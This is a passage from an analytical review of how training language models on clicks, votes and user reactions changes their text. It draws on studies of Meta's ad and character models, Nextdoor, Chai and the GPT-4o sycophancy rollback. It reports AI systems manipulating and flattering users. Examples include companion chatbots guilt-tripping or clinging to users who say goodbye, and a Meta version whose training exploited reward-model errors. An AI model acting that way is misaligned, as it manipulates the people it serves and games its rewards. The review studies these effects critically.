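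Upworthy's headlines also became less effective over time. Stories published one standard deviation later in the site's life had about 27% lower odds of a click. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the style worked best while it was new to readers. If so, readers learned to discount it, and in the formal models such discounting can stop a fault from spreading. But this comparison uses different stories from different months rather than randomised headlines. The site's audience may have changed, and Facebook also changed its ranking in response to Upworthy's methods.

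### Why asking for clicks differs from training on them

Guessing which headline will win is surprisingly difficult. In a survey reported in *LOLA*, people did no better than chance. Jung and An showed Qwen3-8B 2,892 pairs of headlines, each with a clear winner, and asked which headline it would click on. It picked the winner 53.7% of the time, and 86.5% of the time after they fine-tuned it on records of clicks from earlier tests. Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5.5, without such training, scored 72.1%, only slightly better than a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words (69.4%).

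The untrained model also favoured headlines phrased as questions, although questions lowered the click rate. A developer who tells a model to write something engaging may therefore get text with devices that readers ignore or dislike. Teasing questions in that text aren't evidence that such questions attract clicks. To find out what optimising for clicks does, a developer has to train or select on the clicks themselves, as Meta and the neighbourhood network Nextdoor have done.

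### Meta's advertisements

Meta offers advertisers a tool that uses a language model to suggest variations of their text. Advertisers can edit the suggestions and run up to five versions of an advertisement, and Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the language model AdLlama for this tool. All of them work or have worked at Meta.

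They collected about 7 million pairs of advertisements that people had written and tested before the tool existed. The two versions in each pair differed only in the main text. They labelled the version with the higher click-through rate as preferred and trained a reward model on the pairs. On pairs it had not seen, the model identified the winner only about 57% of the time, which is a weak signal to train on. Jung and An's 86.5% is not a fair comparison, because Jung and An used only pairs with a clear winner.

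Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to adjust an earlier version of the tool's model, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that had learned to imitate good advertisements. They added a penalty for each token of the advertisement to the standard objective because the model tended to write texts that were too long. This is direct evidence that a reward learned from clicks can make text too long, but it doesn't show why. Longer advertisements may have attracted more clicks, as longer headlines did at Upworthy, or the reward model may have overestimated how many clicks they would attract.

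The supplementary material also reports that the reward model's scores kept rising during training, but after a certain point the text became irrelevant or repetitive. The team attributed this to over-optimisation, the effect that Gao and colleagues measured. They stopped at a version that still did well with a second reward model, trained on different data, and with a small number of human judges. The released AdLlama was therefore shaped by clicks and at least four safeguards: the length penalty, the drift penalty, the second reward model and the human check.

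Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks from February 2024, with 34,849 American advertisers. It randomly gave about half of them AdLlama and the rest the imitation model AdLlama started from. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.03), a rise from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, or two more clicks per 1,000 views. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Without adjustment for differences between advertisers, the simple averages were 3.04% for the imitation model and 3.44% for AdLlama.

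The trial compares advertisers rather than individual texts, so the effect of the wording alone could be smaller or larger than 6.7%. Advertisers with AdLlama also ran more variations, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8, though they did not create more advertisements. The extra variations give the delivery system a better chance of finding a good one, which would raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. But the figures also include advertisements that used none of the model's suggestions, which would dilute any effect of the wording.

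Jiang and colleagues did not measure accuracy or exaggeration in the main results or the supplement. They also don't report whether AdLlama's advertisements made more unsupported claims than the other model's, used more emotional language or disappointed more customers. They had some reason to check for unsupported claims, because they mention that the synthetic examples used to train the imitation model had higher rates of invented content than the human-written ones. They treat the click rate as a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to give a reliable signal. An advertisement that attracted clicks with a misleading offer and sold nothing would therefore have counted as a success.

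The advertisers' choices are a further safeguard, but an uncertain one, because advertisers can recognise and reject a false claim about their products but also benefit from an exaggerated one. They evidently liked AdLlama's suggestions, since they used more of them. Simulated shoppers and real people also preferred the tuned model's sales pitches in El and Zou's experiment, where misrepresentation was rare. Meta could settle the question for its own product by checking a sample of the trial's 640,000 variations against the advertisers' original text.

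### Nextdoor's subject lines

Nextdoor sends its users emails that each contain one post from a neighbour. The subject line used to be the first few words of the post. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried to get more clicks by having ChatGPT write the subject line instead. For a post about keeping chickens, the old method produced "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", which got 56% as many clicks.

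Zeng and colleagues thought ChatGPT's line was more informative but looked like marketing. They rewrote the prompt so that ChatGPT would copy the most interesting phrase from the post without changing a character. This did better than letting it write freely, but worse than the old method of using the post's first few words. They beat the old method only when they added a reward model to choose between those opening words and ChatGPT's phrase.

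| How Nextdoor produced the subject line | Visits (sessions), compared with the first few words |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes its own | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT copies a phrase from the post | −2.8% |
| Reward model chooses between the copied phrase and the first few words | +1% |

The final system also raised the number of weekly users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. Zeng and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures.

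The reward model was trained on about 50,000 pairs of subject lines that Nextdoor had shown to different groups of users. It predicted the winner about 67% of the time, while an OpenAI model without this training was right 42.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The system used rejection sampling with two candidates, ChatGPT's line and the opening words of the neighbour's post, and the reward model often kept the opening words. It picked ChatGPT's line in only 37% of the cases where users had preferred it. Zeng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning a small model to write the winning lines directly, but most of its lines that the reward model approved were identical to the first few words of the post.

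The promotional style, with its exclamation mark and call for support, attracted fewer clicks, so selecting on clicks moved the subject lines towards the way neighbours write. One likely reason is that people get a lot of advertising by email and have learned to ignore anything that resembles it. The same line might do better as an advertisement on Facebook. How selecting on clicks changes a text therefore depends on its original style and what surrounds it.

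The chicken example has another possible explanation, which makes clicks look less useful as a measure of quality. The old subject line breaks off before it reveals what the petition is for, so the reader has to open the post to find out. ChatGPT's line states the purpose. Readers may have clicked because the first line was authentic, because it was incomplete, or both, and comparing these two lines can't show which. Nextdoor's engineers later used the same device deliberately. In their prompt, they asked for lines that arouse curiosity and suggested cutting off the last part of a long line, as in "Yesterday, my son found a dog barking at ...".

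Withholding information from a headline doesn't always increase engagement. Aperstein and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, who found that engagement first rises and then falls as headlines become more concrete. Readers may ignore a headline that is too vague, and may not need the article if the headline tells them too much.

Some of the winning subject lines were dramatic. "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car" beat "Good morning neighbors.", and another winner reported that a firework had set fire to a condo. For a health alert, the reward model scored the neighbour's opening words higher than ChatGPT's summary, which the engineers attributed to the urgency of those words. Nextdoor's results are therefore evidence against a link between clicks and promotional language, but not against one between clicks and drama. The drama came from the posts themselves,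 and ChatGPT had little opportunity to exaggerate because it had to copy their exact words.

When ChatGPT wrote five candidates instead of one, the best scored 42% higher on the reward model. But in live tests, choosing from more than two candidates brought no clear benefit over choosing from two. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to noise from a technical difference in that experiment, though over-optimisation could also explain it.

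### What models add and what people vote for

Longer text gives a writer more ways to be engaging. For *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Reddit, Quora and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. For each of 900 of these questions, they chose four answers ranging from the least to the most popular. They then asked four language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write an answer for each of the same four levels of engagement.

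Another model scored every answer on three qualities: logic (claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning), affect (emotion and appeals to shared values) and expression (readability, framing and memorable phrases). On a sample of 100 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The table shows how strongly each quality was associated with the level of engagement, on a scale from −1 to 1. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the generated answers.

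| Quality | Real answers, subjective questions | Real answers, objective questions | Generated answers, subjective questions | Generated answers, objective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Affect | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Expression | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

When the model optimised for engagement, it increased logic, affect and expression, with the largest increase in logic. Among real answers, the more popular ones had slightly less explicit reasoning and were somewhat better expressed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models give logic too much weight, and that votes rise with affect and expression.

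The second half of that conclusion needs qualification because the association with affect is very weak and the one with expression is modest. Expression also includes readability, which improves an answer without making it more sensational. The numbers for generated answers are much higher partly because the model was following an instruction. It could write a deliberately poor answer for the lowest level and a polished one for the highest, whereas real votes also depend on luck, timing and the author's reputation. The difference in the order of the three qualities is therefore more informative than the difference in the size of the numbers.

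Students often preferred the models' plain style in a study by Zhang and colleagues, which showed 100 of them pairs of answers, one written by a person and one generated, and asked which they would rather like or endorse. The majority preferred the generated answer in 60% of 134 pairs, although they thought the other looked more human in 93%. Votes on a website don't directly show whether voters would prefer a model's answer, because they compare human answers with one another. The students' replies are also stated preferences, which may not match what they would do while scrolling.

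The effect of training a model on real votes depends on how the developer uses them. Suppose a developer fine-tuned a model on the most popular of every 16 human answers. If votes and qualities followed a bell curve with the associations in the table, the selected answers would score almost 0.4 standard deviations above average on expression, about 0.1 above on affect and 0.15 below on logic. The model would learn to write in a livelier way and explain itself a little less. Readers might welcome less explanation, since the models explain so much by default, but it could also make errors harder to spot.

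Reinforcement learning could have a different effect. Shapira and colleagues showed that its effect depends on which of the model's own drafts earn high rewards, not on which human answers do. In the generated answers, logic, affect and expression rose together. A reward model that had learned from real votes to score expression highly might therefore also favour the drafts with the most reasoning, because they were the best expressed. A result from Zhang and colleagues fits this: a predictor trained on real votes ranked the generated answers largely in the intended order (correlation 0.76). A predictor trained on the models' version of engagement was useless for real answers (correlation −0.07).

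Votes are also a less reliable guide than Upworthy's clicks, because nobody randomised which answers people saw. Zhang and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, but early answers and those by well-known authors still get more votes. Jung and An cite Loghmani's warning that fine-tuning on such data teaches a model these accidental associations.

In an earlier project, *ViCo*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write comments on TikTok videos, using likes as the reward. Early comments collect more likes, so they trained the reward model only on pairs in which the later comment was the more popular one. In their example, "Aww this is so cute." had 89 likes, while "Those smiles are worth everything!" had 19,899. The second comment is more emotional, but it is also more specific. Sun and colleagues treated generic comments as the main fault to avoid, and gave more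 weight in training to comments that would not fit many other videos. Because comments like these make no factual claims, the project provides little evidence about accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make generated answers more like popular human ones. Their method removes passages that explain too much and has a model fill the gaps more naturally. The revised answers were about 30% shorter. Students preferred them to real answers in 67% of pairs, compared with 60% for the unrevised answers, but this difference could be due to chance. However, three independent model judges found unsupported additions in about 7% of 200 revised answers, even though the instructions required the facts to stay the same.

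### Attempts to gain clicks without clickbait

The idea of using clickbait's methods for honest purposes predates today's chatbots. *Examining the Role of Clickbait Headlines to Engage Readers* (2019) proposed training a model on every type of clickbait headline so that it could attract readers to reliable health articles. The headlines were to stay close to the content so that readers would find what they had come for. The paper did not test this proposal or explain how a model trained on clickbait would meet that condition.

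Aperstein and colleagues add a penalty for clickbait while the model is writing. Each possible next word gets the score

log p(word) + λ₊ · (engagement score) − λ₋ · (clickbait score),

where p is the model's usual probability for the word, and λ₊ and λ₋ set the strength of the bonus and the penalty. The penalty comes from another small model, which estimates how likely the headline so far is to be clickbait. Without it, the system wrote the "Frenzy of High-Stakes Bets" headline about Venezuela.

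With the penalty, it wrote "Venezuela's Desperate Struggle Highlights Troubled Citizens' Frenzied Quest for Luck." This drops the high stakes but is still sensational. For a plain report that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract, the version with the penalty was "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" It leaves out the sum, which the version without the penalty kept, and hints at a scandal that the original doesn't mention.

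Aperstein and colleagues regard the controlled headlines as more restrained and more faithful to the source, but these two examples suggest otherwise. The design may explain why. The clickbait scorer assesses only the wording of the new headline, without comparing it with the article or the original headline, so it can penalise phrases that resemble the clickbait in its training data but not unsupported claims. The approach may still work with a scorer that checks the source, but Aperstein and colleagues haven't shown that it does.

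Nextdoor's rule against changing even one character is cruder but probably better at preventing made-up content. It works only when someone has already written the text, and a quotation can still mislead if it ends in the wrong place.

Newsrooms can also use clicks to guide a language model without training it. Chartbeat, which sells software to publishers, says in *In conversation* that its headline tool sends a model the article and, where available, headlines that won the publisher's earlier tests. These examples show the model the publisher's style, but also whatever made those headlines win. If the past winners were sensational, they would encourage the model to write more sensational headlines.

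Researchers at Yale have tried to teach language models why headlines work, not just which ones do (Sudhir, 2026, *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait*). ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines* reports their concern that a model trained directly on winning headlines learns to copy words such as "shocking", which attract clicks until readers stop trusting them. Tong Wang, K. Sudhir and Hengguang Zhou instead had a language model propose hypotheses about why one headline had beaten another, then tested the hypotheses on other headlines from Upworthy.

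The method could reduce errors from hypotheses that hold only for a few stories, such as that the word "shocking" always helps, because these should fail when the researchers test them on other stories. But a correct hypothesis can still lead to clickbait. If readers click because a headline hides the key fact, a model that learns this will hide such facts more skilfully. Researchers can't use the Upworthy archive to rule out this strategy, because it records only how often people saw and clicked each headline, not whether they read the article or felt misled.

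## Companion chatbots tuned to keep people talking

Chatbot users decide after every reply whether to continue, so a company can collect many more signals from a conversation than from a headline, which people decide only once whether to click. Makers of companion apps, which offer friends, partners and fictional characters to talk to, have the most reason to use these signals because they sell conversation. It is also harder to tell when a conversation with a companion is too long than when one with an assistant is. An hour is too long to spend getting one fact from an assistant, but an hour of role-play may be exactly what someone wanted.

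### Chai's choice among four replies

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt by Chai Research, which runs a companion app, to tune a chatbot to keep people talking. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels because ordinary dialogue data had produced bland replies. A much smaller reward model then chose among four replies to each message, a method called rejection sampling, which left the chatbot's weights unchanged.

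The reward model learned from user behaviour. In one kind of labelling, a reply was engaging if the user kept talking, and not engaging if it was the last reply or one of the last few in a conversation. In another, a reply was bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one. To compare the labels, the company gave each version of the chatbot to a separate group of about 10,000 new users and followed them for 30 days. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

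| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Retention is the share of new users who use the app on day 30. If retention would otherwise have been 10%, the best version raised it to about 13%. According to the abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, but the largest gain in the results is 54%, which includes the effect of switching to a differently fine-tuned chatbot. The version with the highest retention lengthened conversations by only 17%.

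Selecting replies that kept people talking made conversations almost a quarter longer. Avoiding replies that people rejected hardly changed the length but raised retention by twice as much. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which users don't necessarily value longer sessions more. Chai's users could also rate replies from one to four stars, and they gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to avoid one-star replies lengthened conversations by 9%, while one trained to favour four-star replies had no clear effect. These users may have been responding in large part to the absence of bad replies.

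The experiment by Irvine and colleagues shows that selection can raise engagement. It does not show how selection changed the text, because the researchers did not report the length, tone or accuracy of the replies, or how often the replies flattered the user or ended with a question.

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested dialogue models tuned on several signals from deployed conversations. The signals improved the models overall, so a more engaging chatbot was in some cases also a better one. But models tuned for longer conversations tended to produce more controversial and unfriendly messages than the original model did, while those tuned on the sentiment of users' replies or on their reactions tended to produce fewer.

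A continuation signal might also favour romantic messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and people who want a long romantic conversation would produce the same pattern. But a reward model trained to predict continuation learns from correlations, so it might score such messages highly whether or not they cause people to stay.

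### How Meta developed fifteen versions

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel*, published by Meta in March 2026, describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, spanning early 2024 to spring 2025. Meta built them on its open model Llama 3.1 70B. It developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and tested the other eight on live users.

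Each version went through much the same cycle. Engineers sampled recent conversations, filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates and capped each character at 3% of the sample. Annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and the engineers trained reward models on these choices. They used the reward models to pick the best drafts for fine-tuning and to score replies during reinforcement learning. They then tested each new version on benchmarks and style measures and ran a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic for each version.

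The reward was therefore mainly the annotators' opinion of what was engaging, and Meta used users' behaviour mostly to check the annotators' judgements. Meta preferred annotators because it found behavioural data noisy, though annotators' opinions were noisy too. In one experiment, a reward model trained on annotators' choices agreed with a single annotator on about 60% of pairs. When three annotators agreed on a pair, the model agreed with them about 71% of the time.

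Meta reports two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days in the test period on which a user was active. Depth is the total activity of users who were active at all, and an appendix gives the number of messages sent as an example. In the table, the lifts come from the A/B tests, and the win rates show how often the reward model preferred the new version's replies to the previous version's, on conversations from users and from internal testing.

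| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, internal | Average reply (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 67.8 |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% | 55.2 |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% | 45.2 |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% | 50.8 |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% | 50.2 |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% | 42.7 |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% | 40.6 |
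| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% | 44.8 |

The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions. Meta writes that seven of the eight versions improved both measures, but by its own figures seven improved breadth, seven improved depth, and only six improved both. Some of the gains had little to do with the text. Version 9 introduced image generation, which raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate test, about as much as version 9 did as a whole. A seven-day test is also too short to detect the gradual disappointment that Narayanan warned about.

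### What happened to the text

Meta tracked the style of the replies, though it didn't take every measure on every version.

| Measure | Earliest figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with positive sentiment | 47.3% (version 1) | 63.0% (version 8) |
| Replies with a list | 3.9% (version 2) | 13.2% (version 15) |
| Replies with an emoji | 27.8% (version 1) | 16.7% (version 12) |
| Average length in tokens | 51.9 (version 1) | 44.8 (version 15) |
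| Replies that break the character's instructions | 26.6% (version 2) | 5.8% (version 8) |
| Long, badly formatted blocks of text | 12.2% (version 5) | 0.9% (version 14) |

These figures come from the appendix and don't always match the discussion in the main text, which seems to attach several percentages to the wrong measures. For example, the discussion reports a 238.5% change in emoji use, which exactly matches the rise in lists. It also reports spikes in emoji use in versions 11 and 12. In the appendix, the share of replies with an emoji fell to 10.3% in version 9, doubled in version 10 and was lower in versions 11 and 12. The surge therefore came earlier than the discussion reports, and it didn't take the share above its starting level. The number of emojis per reply may have changed differently.

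The rise in positive sentiment looks most like inflation. Over half of it came before the launch, when the model had had little public use, so the annotators' taste probably explains the rise better than users' behaviour does. A language model judged the sentiment of each reply but not whether it suited the conversation, and cheerful replies may suit a character created to be cheerful.

The chatbot also picked up stock phrases. "OMG" appeared in 4.1% of replies, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%. Meta wrote a program to strip such phrases from the training data, which cut repetitive phrases in live conversations by 60%.

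Version 7 scored lower than the Llama model of the same size on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems (50.5% compared with 68.0%), and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (79.5% compared with 83.6%). Engagement pressure doesn't explain the timing well, because the MATH score was lowest in version 2, at 35.4%, and recovered to 58.7% by version 14, while engagement was rising. The model probably lost some mathematical ability when Meta retrained it for casual chat, which can happen with any narrow fine-tuning, and regained part of it as the training data improved. The score on one coding benchmark kept falling, from 86.0% for the Llama model to 66.6% in version 7 and 55.8% in version 14. Meta did not train a comparison model on the same amount of chat chosen for some other quality, so we can't tell how much of either change engagement caused.

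### Version 12 and the signals Meta avoided

Version 12 was the clearest failure. The reward model scored its replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, the highest win rate of any version, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% (±2.7 points). On internal conversations, the reward model scored the previous version higher. Meta concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors, the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. It decided that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally near 60%.

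Meta's figures don't support that threshold. Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on users' conversations and were among the most successful releases, although *CharacterFlywheel* lists version 14 among those that kept to the rule. A large gap between the two win rates seems a better warning sign, because version 12 was the only one to lose clearly on internal conversations, but many other rules would also fit that single failure.

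Version 12's text hardly differed from version 11's on the style measures. Its replies were about as long, and 16.7% contained an emoji, compared with 15.9% for version 11. Users evidently disliked something these measures missed, because they wrote less to the over-optimised version. Measuring real engagement therefore protected the text from a faulty prediction of engagement, but it would not have done so if users had liked the fault.

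Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. It judged them unsafe as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for reasons that concern when and why people react:

- People often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so the model learns to prefer wordy answers to questions.
- They tend to give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the model learns to prefer flattery. Meta compares this to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
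- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, so the model can score the kind of conversation instead of the reply.
- The models also give too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest reply.

Meta therefore used the continuation and thumbs-up models only as additional scores when choosing drafts for fine-tuning.

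Another Meta team did use a reaction signal in reinforcement learning, for the general assistant Meta AI. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* compares three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to a predicted heart reaction, which users leave on about one reply in 1,000. The version with the largest weight received 28% more hearts than the version with zero weight. Its replies were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks but were about the same length, partly because the team had made sure that length had little effect on the reward model's scores. Its score on a separate reward model for helpfulness fell by 16%.

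This version also said goodbye too often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and closing questions such as "How can I help you further?" became about half as common. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so the model had learned to finish conversations. The goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. Replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so adding two of them per 100 replies would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone. The three versions otherwise had the same training, so comparing them gives stronger evidence than the history of Meta's characters that rewarding a reaction makes text more effusive. The comparison is also evidence that rewarding an engagement signal doesn't always make a model prompt people to keep talking.

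A style can spread during training even when it is hidden from the reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* describes an experiment in which engineers removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. Meta attributes this to the model copying and amplifying emojis from earlier turns of its training conversations. But the reward model may also have given higher scores to an excited tone, which tends to come with emojis. Repeating the experiment on conversations without emojis would help to separate these explanations. If Meta is right, habits can carry over from one version to the next through the conversations that engineers collect for training. Meta began to clean those conversations as well for this reason.

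### Whether monitoring removed the inflation

Meta presents this history as evidence that careful monitoring lets engineers detect a fault in one version and remove it within a few more. Length is the best example. Replies grew until version 8 and then shrank. The versions with the largest gains in breadth and depth had the shortest replies, so people evidently don't need longer replies to use a chatbot more.

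A critic could cite the same history as evidence of pressure towards inflated text. Meta needed a penalty for very long replies, a filter for comparisons in which one reply was much longer or had many more emojis, and a program to remove stock phrases. Without these safeguards, the text might have turned out very differently.

Both readings can be true, but it matters more which faults Meta monitored. Meta reports no measure of flattery, of factual accuracy in conversation, or of attempts to stop people leaving. Its figures for positive sentiment end at version 8, when the share was highest. Meta had a commercial reason to remove the repetitive phrases and blocks of text it did measure, because they annoy users, but it would have less reason to look for a fault that users enjoy.

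### Replies to people who say goodbye

A goodbye is a good test of whether a chatbot tries to keep people talking, because the user has just said they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps this way. GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract mentions "real farewells". It exchanged four messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them classified each reply.

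| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37% leaves out Flourish, a wellness app, and combines mild and serious cases. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a polite host might also say. Replies that implied the user was hurting the companion, or described physically holding the user back, made up about 13% of all replies from the five apps.

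De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye, and they randomly varied its reply. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The wording of the neutral goodbye differed slightly between the two experiments.

| Answer to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
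|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The researchers' main result, up to 14 times more messages, amounts to three or four messages and less than a minute and a half. The participants were also paid to take part, and the experiment required them to choose a goodbye from a list. But all five manipulative answers kept people longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the teaser, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every kind of manipulative answer, but enjoyment explained none of the effect. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that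 had continued and found that three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave, and that many had gone on only to be polite.

A simple continuation signal would count all of this as success. The loosest version of Chai's label marks a reply as engaging if the user answers it at all, even with an angry complaint or a second goodbye. Requiring two further messages, as Chai later did, would exclude some of these cases but still include most conversations that the teaser prolonged.

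A company that tuned its chatbot for retention as well as conversation length could end up with fewer of the clingier replies, which people said would make them quit, and more teasers, which kept people talking longest and had no detectable effect on their intention to quit. However, these ratings come from people who read a single exchange in an imaginary app, and users might find the same teaser more irritating if they heard it every night.

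### Where the clinging comes from

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the manipulative replies result from optimisation, developers' instructions or fine-tuning. Comparing the apps doesn't settle the question. Chai has published evidence that it selected replies to lengthen conversations, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that produced any. Chai may have changed its methods between 2023 and the audit, and nobody has published comparable details for PolyBuzz or Talkie. The result for Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but Flourish differs from the others in its purpose and characters as well as its business model.

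Clingy text may also come from fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may be possessive by design. If dramatic characters attract more users, engagement can favour clingy text through the choice of characters, much as a recommender does, without anyone training the model on it.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 young adults who had had romantic relationships with AI companions. Most also shared parts of their chats. When one told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it when life got better. Others described companions that ended every turn with a question. In the most serious case, a companion threatened suicide when the user wanted to break up, but another user had based that companion on a book character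 with a mental illness.

Chen and Hiniker connect these patterns to companies' need for profit. Their participants also included people in relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they did not examine how any of the models were trained or how common the behaviour was. Their study does document how people attached to a companion experience such messages, which a 15-minute experiment with strangers can't do.

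Long sessions may also have causes outside the conversation. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined every feature of five popular companion apps and found many designs in all five that benefit the company at the user's expense. Linky sets daily tasks and includes slot-machine games, and HiWaifu suggests similar characters whenever the user closes a chat. An app like this could keep people for hours with ordinary text, so time spent in it is weak evidence about the writing.

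Researchers have begun to build tests for the text itself. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives a model judge a list of "engagement hooks", including cliffhangers, unfinished topics and remarks such as "I was waiting for you". A reply fails if it contains even one hook, and the list also includes "It's so great to see you!" A high failure rate could therefore reflect manipulation or just warmth, and researchers would need to report results for each hook separately to distinguish them.

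Another recent audit, *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), examined how Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 responded to vulnerable users, and found that they did less to draw people out than chatbots tuned for engagement would be expected to. The paper uses "engagement" to mean active attention to a person's distress, which none of the three sustained. GPT-4.1 asked fewer follow-up questions over four weeks, and in exploratory comparisons it asked fewer of people who reported more depression, anxiety or loneliness. A chatbot that asked questions only to prolong conversations would be expected to ask these users more. The result also makes counts of prompts to continue harder to interpret, because a follow-up question that only prolongs small talk may be what a distressed person needs.

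## General assistants: the GPT-4o update, company objectives and audits

People mainly use general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to get something done, so a long conversation is more often a sign of failure than it is with a companion chatbot. The companies that make these assistants still want people to like the replies and come back. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. This is the best-documented case of a deployed assistant getting worse after being trained on users' reactions, although the exact cause is still uncertain.

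### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

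The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives an example of the flattery. As a joke, one user proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT's reply described the plan as promising. OpenAI acknowledged more serious faults, writing that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

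OpenAI first explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week of the rollback. It said it had paid too much attention to "short-term feedback" and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second explanation, from May 2, is more specific. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, better memory of past conversations, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

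The two accounts are not fully consistent. The first describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a routine part of training, while the second describes the reward based on them as an addition. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had collected them for years. OpenAI may have used them differently before, for example to select fine-tuning data.

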